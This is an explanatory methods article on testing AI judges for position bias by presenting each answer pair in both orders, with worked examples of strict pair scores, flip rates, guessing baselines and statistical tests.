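# Pass@1 on position-swapped answer pairs as a test for position bias in AI judges

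## Why the order of two answers matters when a model judges them

Developers of language models often use one model, called a judge, to grade the answers of others. The judge reads a question and two candidate answers labelled A and B, writes its reasoning, and names the answer it considers correct or better. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this pairwise comparison as the dominant way of using judges. In the paper's notation, the judge's input is (Q, R1, R2), a question and two responses, and its output is (C, V), an optional written explanation and a verdict.

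One of the two answers has to come first, and a sound judge would reach the same verdict in either order. Many judges instead favor the answer in a particular position, and a judge with a strong enough bias can get a respectable score on a test without comparing the answers at all.

People rely on these verdicts in several places, most visibly in benchmarks. No program can check open-ended writing, such as a travel blog, against an answer key, so tests of such writing use a model to grade the answers. *RRC* (2026) lists AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2 and WildBench as commonly used chat benchmarks.

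Judges also supply rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the answers that earned more. When no rule can compute the reward, a judge's preference can serve as the reward instead. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained role-playing models this way in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*. If the judge favors the first position, some of the reward goes to answers because they appeared first in the prompt.

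Multiple-choice tests have the same structure, usually with four options instead of two. Some measure knowledge, and others measure values. For example, in *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions for each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattering the user, with exactly one misaligned option per question. They sampled 20 answers to each question and measured the share that chose the misaligned option. A model with a habit of answering C would look badly behaved on such a test if the misaligned option was usually C. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) guards against this in its own two-option mode by randomising the order of the options and, separately, the letter each one gets.

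### Written verdicts and letter probabilities

A tester can get a verdict from a model in two ways. In generative evaluation, the model writes its answer, usually after some reasoning, and the tester scores what it wrote. In the other method, the tester looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word) before it has written anything, and takes whichever answer letter has the higher probability. This second method takes little compute, but its verdicts can be badly wrong.

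Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-14B three ways on the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers and 75.8% in a conventional letter-probability setup with five worked examples and no chat formatting. Verma then put the questions in the model's chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply. The score fell to 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between written answers and this last setup was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, so no single correction works for all three models.

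The method gives no sign when it fails, because it always returns a number. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked for a forecast chosen from five permitted numbers. On one item, Qwen3-4B was almost certain to begin by answering the quoted question, and the five permitted numbers together held about five parts in a trillion of the probability. Rescaling those five values to sum to one still yields a forecast that looks normal. The practice also occurs in judging software. Of 131 judge configurations that Guo and colleagues counted in OpenCompass, an evaluation toolkit, 27 quote a lettered question and read the judge's first A or B.

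*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities are a poor guide to what instruction-tuned models write, and that they show more selection bias than the written text does. If a judge's letter probabilities favor one position, that is therefore only weak evidence that its written verdicts do too.

(The term itself has a second use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), "generative evaluation" means free answers with no options on show. A judge always sees both answers.)

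AI judges usually sample their written verdicts, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled attempt succeeds.

### What one fixed order hides

A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is better still has to choose one. It may guess at random, or it may have a position bias, a systematic tendency to choose the answer in a given position. Neither kind of verdict carries any information about the answers. A judge that guesses is right about half the time wherever the correct answers are placed, while the score of a judge with a position bias depends on how often the correct answer is in the position it favors.

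*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a test of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on a school science question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat at A, followed by light, solar and electrical. The model answered A, which is correct. The experimenters then rotated the options so that heat was at B, then C, then D. The model answered A every time, which meant choosing electrical, then solar, then light. It had some knowledge of the right answer, since it still gave heat between 0.32 and 0.44 of the option probability in the three rotated versions, but it gave more to whichever option came first. Anyone who had seen only the original order would have concluded that the model knew the answer.

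Now take a made-up test of ten questions, two answers each, where the correct answer happens to stand at A in eight of them.

| Judge | Right when the correct answer is at A | Right when it is at B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the answers, with a few mistakes | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Always names A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |

The totals are identical. The breakdown hardly helps, since the whole difference in the last group is one question. If every correct answer were in position A, the second judge would score 100%.

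Some answer keys favor certain positions. When GPT-4o wrote the four-option questions for *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), it put the correct answer at B or C around 80% of the time. If those answers were split evenly between B and C, a model that always answered B would score about 40%, compared with 25% by chance. *SCOPE* (2025) calls a correct answer that comes from position alone a "lucky hit" and warns that a model can reach high accuracy this way without properly understanding the questions.

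Balancing the answer key, with half the correct answers at A and half at B, removes the advantage of a judge that always picks A, which then scores 50%. It helps much less with a biased judge that is partly competent, which is probably the more common kind. A judge that identifies the correct answer to half the questions and picks A for the rest scores 75% on a balanced key, the same as an unbiased judge that makes mistakes on a quarter of the questions.

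One could check for position bias by comparing the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is A with its accuracy when the correct answer is B, or by counting how often it picks each letter. Counting catches strong cases. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) had an unremarkable accuracy of 0.84 on 50 four-option questions, and only a count of its answers showed that it had chosen D 22 times, when chance would suggest 12 or 13.

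But when each question is shown in only one order, the correct answers at each position belong to different questions, and some questions are harder than others. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had models score each option without seeing the others, so order could not affect the scores. GPT-4.1 mini was still only 77.4% accurate when the correct option was at D. Some of those questions had options like "all of the above", which make little sense in isolation and which test writers often put last. Accuracy at D rose to 82.6% when Hanna and Feng excluded them, so part of the apparent position effect came from the questions themselves.

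The same study has an example of the opposite problem, where order sensitivity changes but accuracy does not. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer in at least one rotation of the options on about 20% of its MMLU questions. When it first answered in free text and then matched that text to an option, the share fell to under 13%. Accuracy was about 82% with both methods.

### How MT-Bench measured position bias

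*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known early measurement of position bias. The paper tested whether strong models could replace human graders on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding.

To isolate the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues created pairs of answers of similar quality. They gave GPT-3.5 each first-turn question twice, with enough randomness in sampling for the two answers to differ somewhat. Three judges then compared every pair in both orders. Their instructions were to avoid position biases and to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict of A, B or a tie.

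| Judge | Consistent in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in three quarters of the pairs and never favoured the second. This imbalance is stronger evidence of position bias than its low score in the consistency column, because a judge that chose at random would also contradict itself often, but would favour the first and second answers about equally.

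When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was mostly toward the second answer. Evidently, part of its earlier bias was toward the label "Assistant A" as well as toward a position. GPT-4's figures barely changed.

Written explanations did not prevent position bias. In one case, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and organised. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 preferred that one, again citing greater detail, and either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own.

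These figures are close to a worst case, because the answers were so alike that even people could not always tell them apart. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, but on 67.5% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a closer match. Consistency also varied by subject, from 36% on humanities questions to 86% on maths and coding.

All three judges have also long been superseded, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the same slot in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to pick a winner.

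The 2023 paper's remedy for position bias has held up better than the rest of the paper. Zheng and colleagues called the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They treated inconsistent results as ties. They also mention a looser alternative, assigning positions at random and letting the bias average out over many comparisons. That can work for ranking models, but it doesn't make individual verdicts any more reliable.

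The strict rule requires twice as many calls and discards some verdicts. Zheng and colleagues report 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts on first-turn questions, based on 859 votes without ties. Including ties and inconsistent verdicts raises the number of votes to 1,343 and lowers agreement to 66%, compared with 33% for random voting.

Later work has kept the rule but handles inconsistent pairs in different ways. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), which uses judges to pick the best of several responses, gives each answer in such a pair half a point. Cao and colleagues drop these pairs from training.

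In all of these uses, judging the answers in both orders helps protect the comparison from position bias, and nobody needs to know which answer is right. When the tester does know, the same swap can test the judge. The tester asks each question twice, with the correct answer in position A the first time and position B the second. The judge succeeds only if it is right both times, with a single attempt at each order.

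## How a swapped pair is built and scored

The two versions of a question in this test form a swapped pair. Each pair uses one question and two answers, exactly one of which is correct.

### Choosing the answers

Answer pairs are easiest to build from questions with a checkable solution. Singh and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from each of several models, marked every answer against the known solution, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. If the correct answers had come mostly from a strong model and the incorrect ones from a weak model, a judge could have done well by recognizing the strong model's style. They also never gave a judge answers written by the model it was built on, because earlier studies had found that models recognize and favor their own writing.

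This way of choosing pairs affects the test's difficulty, because a question yields a pair only if the model got it right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 tries. Llama-3.3-70B did so on 34% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and Mistral-Small-24B on 65% of those in DeepScaleR, a collection of olympiad-style maths problems. The requirement removes mostly easy questions for strong models and mostly hard ones for weak models. The remaining questions are moderately difficult for the model that wrote the answers, so a judge's score on these pairs may not hold for questions in general.

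Human labels need more care. If a label is wrong, a good judge fails the pair in both orders, so swapping doesn't help. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. In one task, the judge picks the more relevant of two passages. For the wrong option, the paper used only passages that a human assessor had explicitly rejected, since a passage that is merely missing from a list of relevant ones may still be relevant. An early build of another task reused responses across pairs with contradictory labels, so a judge that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong on nearly half the items.

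The two versions should have the same instructions, question, formatting, answer texts, and model settings, and differ only in the order of the answers. Otherwise, another difference can reveal the correct answer. In one early *JudgeSense* build, the software alternated between correct and incorrect statements in step with its cycle of instruction wordings, so the correct statements could be identified from the wording alone.

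The letters normally stay in place when the answers are swapped, so A always labels the first answer and B the second. A judge that keeps choosing A may therefore favor the first position or the letter itself, and the test can't separate the two. *Position bias* here covers both. Answers that refer to their own place, with phrases such as "unlike the response below", have to be reworded or dropped.

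### Running the judge and reading its verdicts

Each version goes to the judge in a fresh context, because a judge that can see its first verdict may repeat it. Sending many items together may also make verdicts less consistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent Claude Haiku 4.5 identical relevance prompts twice, its verdicts matched 99.0% of the time through a direct connection and 82.9% of the time through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. The program also hid the randomness setting, so batching may not be the whole cause.

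The tester then extracts the letter from each output and maps it back to an answer. Because the answers swap positions, a judge that names A in one order and B in the other has chosen the same answer twice, while a judge that names A both times has flipped, meaning it chose a different answer each time. Code that compares letters instead of answers therefore scores consistent judgments as flips, and vice versa.

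Some outputs contain no usable letter. If the judge finished its reply but the software can't find a verdict in it, Bellibatlu and colleagues keep the item and count a disagreement. If the provider reports that the model declined to answer, they remove the item, since the judge never gave a verdict. This choice can matter a lot, as with one Claude Sonnet model that declined about 25% of the relevance prompts and gave unreadable output on another 22%. Removing refusals means grading such a judge only on the items it didn't refuse, so they also report a version in which every refusal counts as a disagreement.

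For a strict pair score, the simplest policy is to count an unreadable verdict as a failure and report refusals separately. The unreadable share also needs checking before anyone infers a bias from how often the judge names A or B. The same Sonnet model named A in only 4.5% of its preference verdicts because 43% of its outputs were unreadable, not because it had an extreme bias toward B.

Ties need a rule too, if the prompt allows them. When exactly one answer is correct, a tie is simply wrong. Order consistency is less clear-cut, and papers differ:

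- *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which tests judges of recorded speech, counts a tie in both orders as consistent, since the decision is the same.
- *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas, counts a pair as order-sensitive if either order returns a tie.
- *WARP* (2026) records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. One of its judges, DeepSeek v3.2, ended up with ties on 63% and 71% of comparisons in two settings.

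A judge that answered "tie" to everything would score 100% for consistency under the first rule and 0% under the second. The easiest way to avoid this problem is to forbid ties, and the definitions below assume that the judge must pick one of the two answers.

### Four outcomes and the scores they give

Singh and colleagues call the strict pair score "consistent accuracy" and define it as

Acc = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[V(x) = V\*(x) and V(x̄) = V\*(x̄)]

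where the sum runs over every pair x in the test set P. Here x is a pair in its original order and x̄ is the same pair with the answers swapped. V is the judge's verdict and V\* the correct one, which is a different letter in each order. The bracket is worth 1 if both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise. Each of their test sets has about 2,500 pairs, which makes 5,000 prompts.

With a forced choice, each pair has four possible outcomes. The last column gives the counts for a made-up judge on 200 pairs.

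| Outcome | What the judge chose | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | The correct answer twice | 120 |
| Right only with the correct option at A | Letter A twice | 34 |
| Right only with the correct option at B | Letter B twice | 10 |
| Wrong in both orders | The incorrect answer twice | 36 |

All the scores come from these four numbers.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
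| Accuracy with the correct option at A | (120 + 34) / 200 | 77% |
| Accuracy with the correct option at B | (120 + 10) / 200 | 65% |
| Average accuracy | (77% + 65%) / 2 | 71% |
| Strict pair score | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Order consistency | (120 + 36) / 200 | 78% |
| Flip rate | (34 + 10) / 200 | 22% |
| Position gap | 77% − 65% | 12 points |

One could accurately describe this judge as 60%, 71% or 78% reliable, depending on the score. Consistency, the highest figure, is the weakest measure of correctness, because the judge is wrong in both orders on 36 of the 156 consistent pairs. The position gap can also miss inconsistency. If the 44 flips had split 22 to 22, the gap would be zero, even though the judge would still contradict itself on 22% of pairs.

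The strict score follows from consistency and average accuracy, which helps when a paper reports only those two. Call the four counts a, b, c and d, in the order of the first table, and let n be their total. Then

- consistency = (a + d) / n
- 2 × average = (2a + b + c) / n

Adding the two gives (3a + b + c + d) / n. Since a + b + c + d = n, that equals 2a/n + 1. Subtracting 1 and halving leaves a/n, the strict score:

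strict = (consistency + 2 × average − 1) / 2

In the example, the strict score is (0.78 + 1.42 − 1) / 2 = 0.60. Equivalently, the strict score is the average accuracy minus half the flip rate, here 0.71 − 0.11 = 0.60.

If a paper reports only average accuracy, the strict score must still lie between twice the average minus 100% and the average itself. For an average of 71%, the strict score is between 42% and 71%. For an average of 95%, it is between 90% and 95%.

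The formula works only when the judge must pick one of the two answers. Suppose one of the two verdicts was a tie in 6 of the 36 pairs that the example judge got wrong twice. Those pairs would no longer be consistent, so consistency would fall to 75% and the formula would give 58.5%, even though the judge was still right in both orders on 60% of pairs. When there are ties or unreadable outputs, directly counting the pairs the judge got right in both orders is safer.

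Judging the 200 pairs in both orders produces 400 verdicts, but the sample size is still 200. *What Proves You Wrong* points out that treating the two orders as independent observations would double the apparent sample size.

### The same scores under other names

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls the strict score "pair accuracy". Its "accuracy" uses one random order per item, so it estimates average accuracy from half as many verdicts. *ParaPairAudioBench* calls the strict score "ConsistentAcc". Its "Acc@A" is accuracy when the correct recording comes first, and "Acc@B" is accuracy when it comes second.

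Pass@1 more often describes the models that write the answers than the judges. In Singh and colleagues' paper, it is the chance that an answer drawn at random from a model's 20 is correct. They used it to sort the models into a weak group, which scored 0.17 to 0.26 on DeepScaleR, and a strong group, which scored 0.42 to 0.50. They always scored the judges by consistent accuracy. For swapped pairs, "Pass@1" means only that there were no retries or majority votes. Anyone using it for a pair score should state that both orders have to be right, because a reader could easily take it for average accuracy.

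Some papers compare an original order with a changed one rather than A with B. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which tests judges of images, subtracts accuracy in the reversed order from accuracy in the benchmark's original order. The result equals the position gap only if the better image always comes first in the original order. If the better images were split evenly between the two positions, a judge that always chose the first image would score 50% in both orders, and the difference would be zero.

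*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares original and shuffled answer options on the American law school admission test. It counts the questions a model got right in only one of the two versions and applies McNemar's test, which checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. For GPT-5 the counts were 1 and 0 on 77 questions, too few to show anything. The same test suits swapped pairs because each count then corresponds to one position, A or B. If flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 would occur about once in 2,600 tries.

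### When the correct answer always came first

The first version of *JudgeSense* had 75 items, and all of its pairwise items put the correct candidate at A. A judge could therefore look perfect on them by naming A every time. The benchmark's main score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings of the instructions, and most judges scored 1.000 on the pairwise tasks. This score measures agreement between wordings rather than order consistency, but the fixed layout made it just as meaningless, because a judge that always answers A would also score 1.000.

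Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the benchmark with every pairwise item in both orders. The 250 relevance items became 500 prompts and the 130 preference items became 260. A judge that always answers A now scores exactly 50%. The median judge chose A in 51.8% of relevance verdicts and 50.4% of preference verdicts.

The reported accuracy on these tasks is an average over both orders. The best judge on relevance, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 89.9%, so its strict score is between about 80% and 90%.

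*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects a similar mistake in its first version. That version reported 94.9% accuracy for a small evaluator trained to predict which of two replies people preferred, but the tests always showed the preferred reply first. When tested in both orders, the evaluator favored whichever reply came first on 75.8% of pairs. It gets those pairs right only when the preferred reply is first, so subtracting them from 94.9% leaves a strict score of about 19%.

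The corrected version averages the evaluator's numerical scores over the two orders and counts a pair as correct if the preferred reply has the higher average. This rule is more lenient than the strict one because a large margin in one order can outweigh a wrong choice in the other.

### More than two options

With four options, the usual method is to rotate them. In each new prompt, every option moves along one place and the last moves to the front, so after four prompts each option has appeared once at A, B, C and D. This takes 4 prompts per question, compared with 24 for every possible order. An earlier source for the idea is CircularEval, the procedure used in MMBench, a benchmark for models that read images.

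Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, rotated the options this way in a test of knowledge about human genes. Rotation expanded their sample of 2,710 questions, not all of them multiple-choice, to 9,010 prompts, and they sent each one separately. They describe the final results as "aggregated across permutations", which leaves unclear whether they averaged accuracy over the rotations or required a model to be right in every one. The distinction matters more with four options than with two. A model that got three of the four rotations right on every question would have an average accuracy of 75% and a strict score of zero.

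*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) swaps the correct answer with the option in the target position and leaves the other two options in place. The correct answer appears in all four positions, but no single wrong answer does. Some models avoided D, but the design can't show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last position.

Accuracy at each position can also show whether a model uses the content of the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) applies this check to legal questions with the question text removed. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy with the correct option at D equals the rate at which it picks D, and likewise for the other letters. The four accuracies then add up to 100%, as the picking rates do, so any excess over 100% comes from the content of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45.0%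 of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 65.0% with the correct option last and 12.2% with it first. Both accuracies are well above the picking rates, so the model was using some of the content despite its heavy position bias.

### Adding up letter probabilities

Some models have such strong position bias that their written answers are useless. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to hold a set of written values, then tested them on 678 questions with four possible actions each. The models chose the first letter about 95% of the time, whatever the options were. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't help, nor did asking for reasoning.

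So Minder and colleagues presented each question in all four rotations and recorded the log probability the model gave each letter at the start of its reply. They then added up each option's four log probabilities, one from each position, and took the option with the highest total as the model's choice.

A made-up case with two answers shows how adding scores across both orders can cancel position bias. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 1 point and an incorrect answer 0, then adds 3 to whichever comes first. When the correct answer is first, the scores are 4 and 0, so the model picks it. When the correct answer is second, it scores 1 and the incorrect answer scores 3, so the model picks the incorrect one. Across both orders, the correct answer totals 5 and the incorrect one totals 3. The bonus cancels out because each answer receives it once, but the cancellation is exact only if the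 bonus doesn't depend on the answers' content.

The 3-billion-parameter models scored near 67% by this method, but their written letters would have scored almost nothing under the strict rule. That rule requires a model to be right in all four rotations, which means naming a letter other than A three times. A model that names another letter in only 5% of its answers can meet the rule on at most about 7% of questions. The 67% score shows that the models held some information about the right action, but their written verdicts would have revealed very little of it.

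As a check, Minder and colleagues tested a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 240 of the questions, and it scored 92.5% with summed probabilities and 90.8% with written letters. The similar scores support the method in general, but a model that scores 91% with written letters can't have a strong tendency to pick the first letter, so the comparison provides little evidence about the small models. The method also depends on the model being likely to answer with a letter. After further training on chemistry texts, one of the small models gave the four letters a combined probability of only 0.135, down from 0.599, and Minder and colleagues had to rephrase the prompt to get usable scores.

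When a judge compares two answers in both orders, the results can be combined before or after choosing a verdict, and this choice can greatly affect accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that could prefer either answer or call a tie. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, taking the most probable verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy. Combining the probabilities first and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. The likely reason is that two opposite verdicts cancel into a tie, while the probabilities still show which verdict was stronger.

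## What guessing and position bias score on swapped pairs

A judge that ignores correctness can still get anywhere from 0% to 50% of swapped pairs right under strict scoring, depending on how it chooses between the two answers. A strict pair score is hard to interpret without knowing that baseline.

### Judges that know nothing

A judge that always says A has an average accuracy of 50% and a strict score of zero. A judge that tosses a fair coin each time also averages 50%, but its strict score is 25% because it gets both orders right on a quarter of the pairs.

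A judge that only guesses and one that only follows position both pick A with a fixed probability q, whatever the answers contain. Such a judge is right with probability q when the correct answer is at A and 1 − q when it is at B. If the two verdicts are independent, the strict score, which requires being right in both orders, is q(1 − q). It peaks at 25% when q is one half. The judge is wrong in both orders as often as it is right in both, so it picks the same answer in both orders with probability 2q(1 − q), which is its order consistency.

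A judge can also follow a feature of the text that is unrelated to correctness. Suppose it always picks the longer answer, on a test where the longer answer is correct half the time. Swapping the answers doesn't change their lengths, so the judge picks the same answer in both orders. It is right in both orders on half the pairs and wrong in both on the rest.

| Judge | Strict pair score | Average accuracy | Order consistency |
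|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Says A 80% of the time | 16% | 50% | 32% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these judges. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of a model's values, where a model that always picks the same letter averages 50% and so appears to favor neither option.

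The strict score separates the judges but has no single chance level. Sampling error aside, a strict score above 50% shows that the judge's choices are related to correctness, because the strict score never exceeds the average. A score between 25% and 50% rules out coin tossing and pure position bias, but a judge that follows an irrelevant cue could still score in that range. A skilled judge with a strong position bias can score below 25%, so a score that low doesn't mean the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

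A comparison with "random guessing" should therefore state the score that guessing would get. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, in both orders. It counted contradictory verdicts as wrong because they suggest guessing, and described strong models such as GPT-4o as "just slightly better than random guessing". Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, so a judge slightly above 50% would be doing about twice as well as guessing.

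Ties change the baseline again. Tan and colleagues count a pair as correct if one verdict is right and the other is a tie. A judge that picks at random among A, B and tie gets two right verdicts on one ninth of pairs and one right verdict and one tie on two ninths, so it scores 33%.

Order consistency shifts even more. *mimeo* (2026) points out that it can't be compared with 50% when ties are allowed, because the chance rate depends on how often the judge uses each verdict. If two ties count as consistent, the judge that picks evenly among three verdicts is consistent on 33% of pairs. One that ignores the answers and randomly says "tie" 80% of the time, A 10% and B 10% is consistent on 66%.

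### Judges that know some of the answers

Most judges can identify the correct answer to some questions but not all. Suppose three judges can each identify the correct answer to 40% of the questions and differ only in how they choose on the rest.

| On the other 60% of questions | Average accuracy | Strict pair score | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says A | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Tosses a coin | 70% | 55% | 70% |
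| Follows an irrelevant cue | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The coin-tosser's strict score is 55%, which is the 40% of questions it knows plus a quarter of the 60% it doesn't. Of the questions they don't know, the judge that says A gets none right and the cue-follower gets half.

Estimating how many answers a judge knows from its strict score requires an assumption about how it guesses. A strict score of 55% would mean that the judge knows 55% of the answers if it says A whenever it doesn't know, 40% if it tosses a coin instead, and only 10% if it follows an irrelevant cue. The average score doesn't require choosing among these assumptions. Doubling it and subtracting 100% gives the share of answers the judge knows, so an average of 70% would mean 40% in all three cases.

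So for judges like these, average accuracy is the better measure of knowledge, and the strict score measures how often a correct verdict stays correct when the answers are swapped. But this holds only if position bias never affects a question the judge knows the answer to.

### When bias competes with skill

In a second model, bias affects every question. The judge has some skill d at telling the answers apart and a bias b toward position A. The bias raises the judge's probability of being right to σ(d + b) when the correct answer is at A, and lowers it to σ(d − b) when the correct answer is at B. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%.

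If every question is equally hard and the two verdicts are independent, the strict score is the product of the two accuracies. The table holds skill fixed at d = 1.

| Bias b | Right with correct answer at A | Right with it at B | Average accuracy | Strict pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 44% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 26% |

The average now falls too. Accuracy in the favored position, A, is already high, so bias raises it by less than it lowers accuracy in the other position. An unbiased judge with a skill of 0.45 would also average 61%, so averaging the two orders makes the most biased judge in the table look less than half as skilled as it is.

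*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) calculates the size of this effect for rankings built from judges' preferences. Let D be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the probability that it picks the second. For answers of nearly equal quality, averaging over the two orders makes the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality about 1 − D² times its true sensitivity. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so it appears to have about 36% of its true sensitivity.

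For the median of 15 real judges, averaging over both orders preserved 93% of the sensitivity estimated by a model that included position. The loss was modest for most judges, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%.

The correction can also change a ranking. On judgments of MT-Bench answers, a model with no position term ranked claude-v1 first. Adding the term put GPT-4 first, as human voters did. The correction has limits, though. The judge DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in over 99% of swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the position term.

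Converting each accuracy p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), gives estimates of skill and bias. Skill, d, is half the sum of the two log-odds, and bias, b, is half their difference. The 200-pair example in the previous section had accuracies of 77% and 65%, which give d ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ 0.29. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove the corresponding result for judges whose preferences have no answer key. They also show that any amount of data from only one order gives the sum of preference and bias, but not their separate values.

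In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of model to 1977 work on paired comparisons. They stress that a judge's average score over the two orders differs from the score it would get without its bias. In the table, the most biased judge averages 61% over the two orders and would score 73% without its bias. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing average win rates with a model that has a position term, which ordinary logistic regression software can fit.

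The model predicts strict scores less accurately than average scores. In the 200-pair example, multiplying the judge's accuracies in the two orders, 77% and 65%, predicts a strict score of 50%, but the judge scored 60%. Questions differ in difficulty, so a judge tends to get easy ones right in both orders and hard ones wrong in both. Finding the strict score therefore requires counting the pairs the judge gets right in both orders, even when its accuracy in each order is known.

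### The same problem in experiments on perception

The swapped pair closely resembles a design that psychologists call two-alternative forced choice. A participant might hear two intervals of noise and say which one contained a faint tone. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and found little evidence that the design is free of bias, although many researchers had preferred it for that reason.

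*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) also found strong and common order effects in published data, and compared two explanations for them. In the first, which matches the logistic model, people always compare the two intervals but need less evidence to choose one than the other. In the second, people are sometimes undecided and then guess, favoring one response, much like the judges that know 40% of the answers. The two explanations fitted the forced-choice data equally well but gave different estimates of how sensitive people were.

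The same ambiguity affects judges. Average accuracy is a fair measure of a judge's knowledge if position bias matters only when the judge doesn't know which answer is better. But if both bias and skill influence the verdict on every question, the average understates how well the judge can tell answers apart. Liu and colleagues predicted new verdicts much better after adding a position term, but they compared against models with no such term, so their result doesn't settle which account is right.

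García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, recommend letting human participants report that they are undecided, and the 2011 reanalysis of data collected this way favored biased guessing as the explanation. Zhang and colleagues prove that when evaluators of language models must choose A or B, a 70–30 split could come from firm preferences or from evaluators who are undecided most of the time. Forbidding ties makes swapped pairs much easier to score, but it discards information about how often evaluators are undecided.

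### Separating a preference from noise

A flip can come from position bias or from random variation in the judge's output. The direction of the flips helps to distinguish them.

Suppose a judge has no position bias and picks the correct answer to a question with probability p in either order. It picks A both times if it is right when the correct answer is at A and wrong when the correct answer is at B, which has probability p(1 − p). It picks B both times if it is wrong in the first order and right in the second, which has probability (1 − p)p. These probabilities are equal for any p, so without position bias the flips should split about evenly between A and B, however much the questions vary in difficulty.

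For the 200-pair judge, with 34 flips toward A and 10 toward B, the statistic behind McNemar's test is

(34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 576 / 44 ≈ 13.1

With no bias, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 13.1 is strong evidence of a preference for A. Some papers, including *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), subtract 1 from the difference before squaring, which lowers the result here to 12.0. The test excludes the 156 consistent pairs because they don't show the direction of any bias.

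Flips toward A outnumber flips toward B by 24. The other 20 flips split evenly between A and B, and could come from noise or from biases that favor different positions on different questions.

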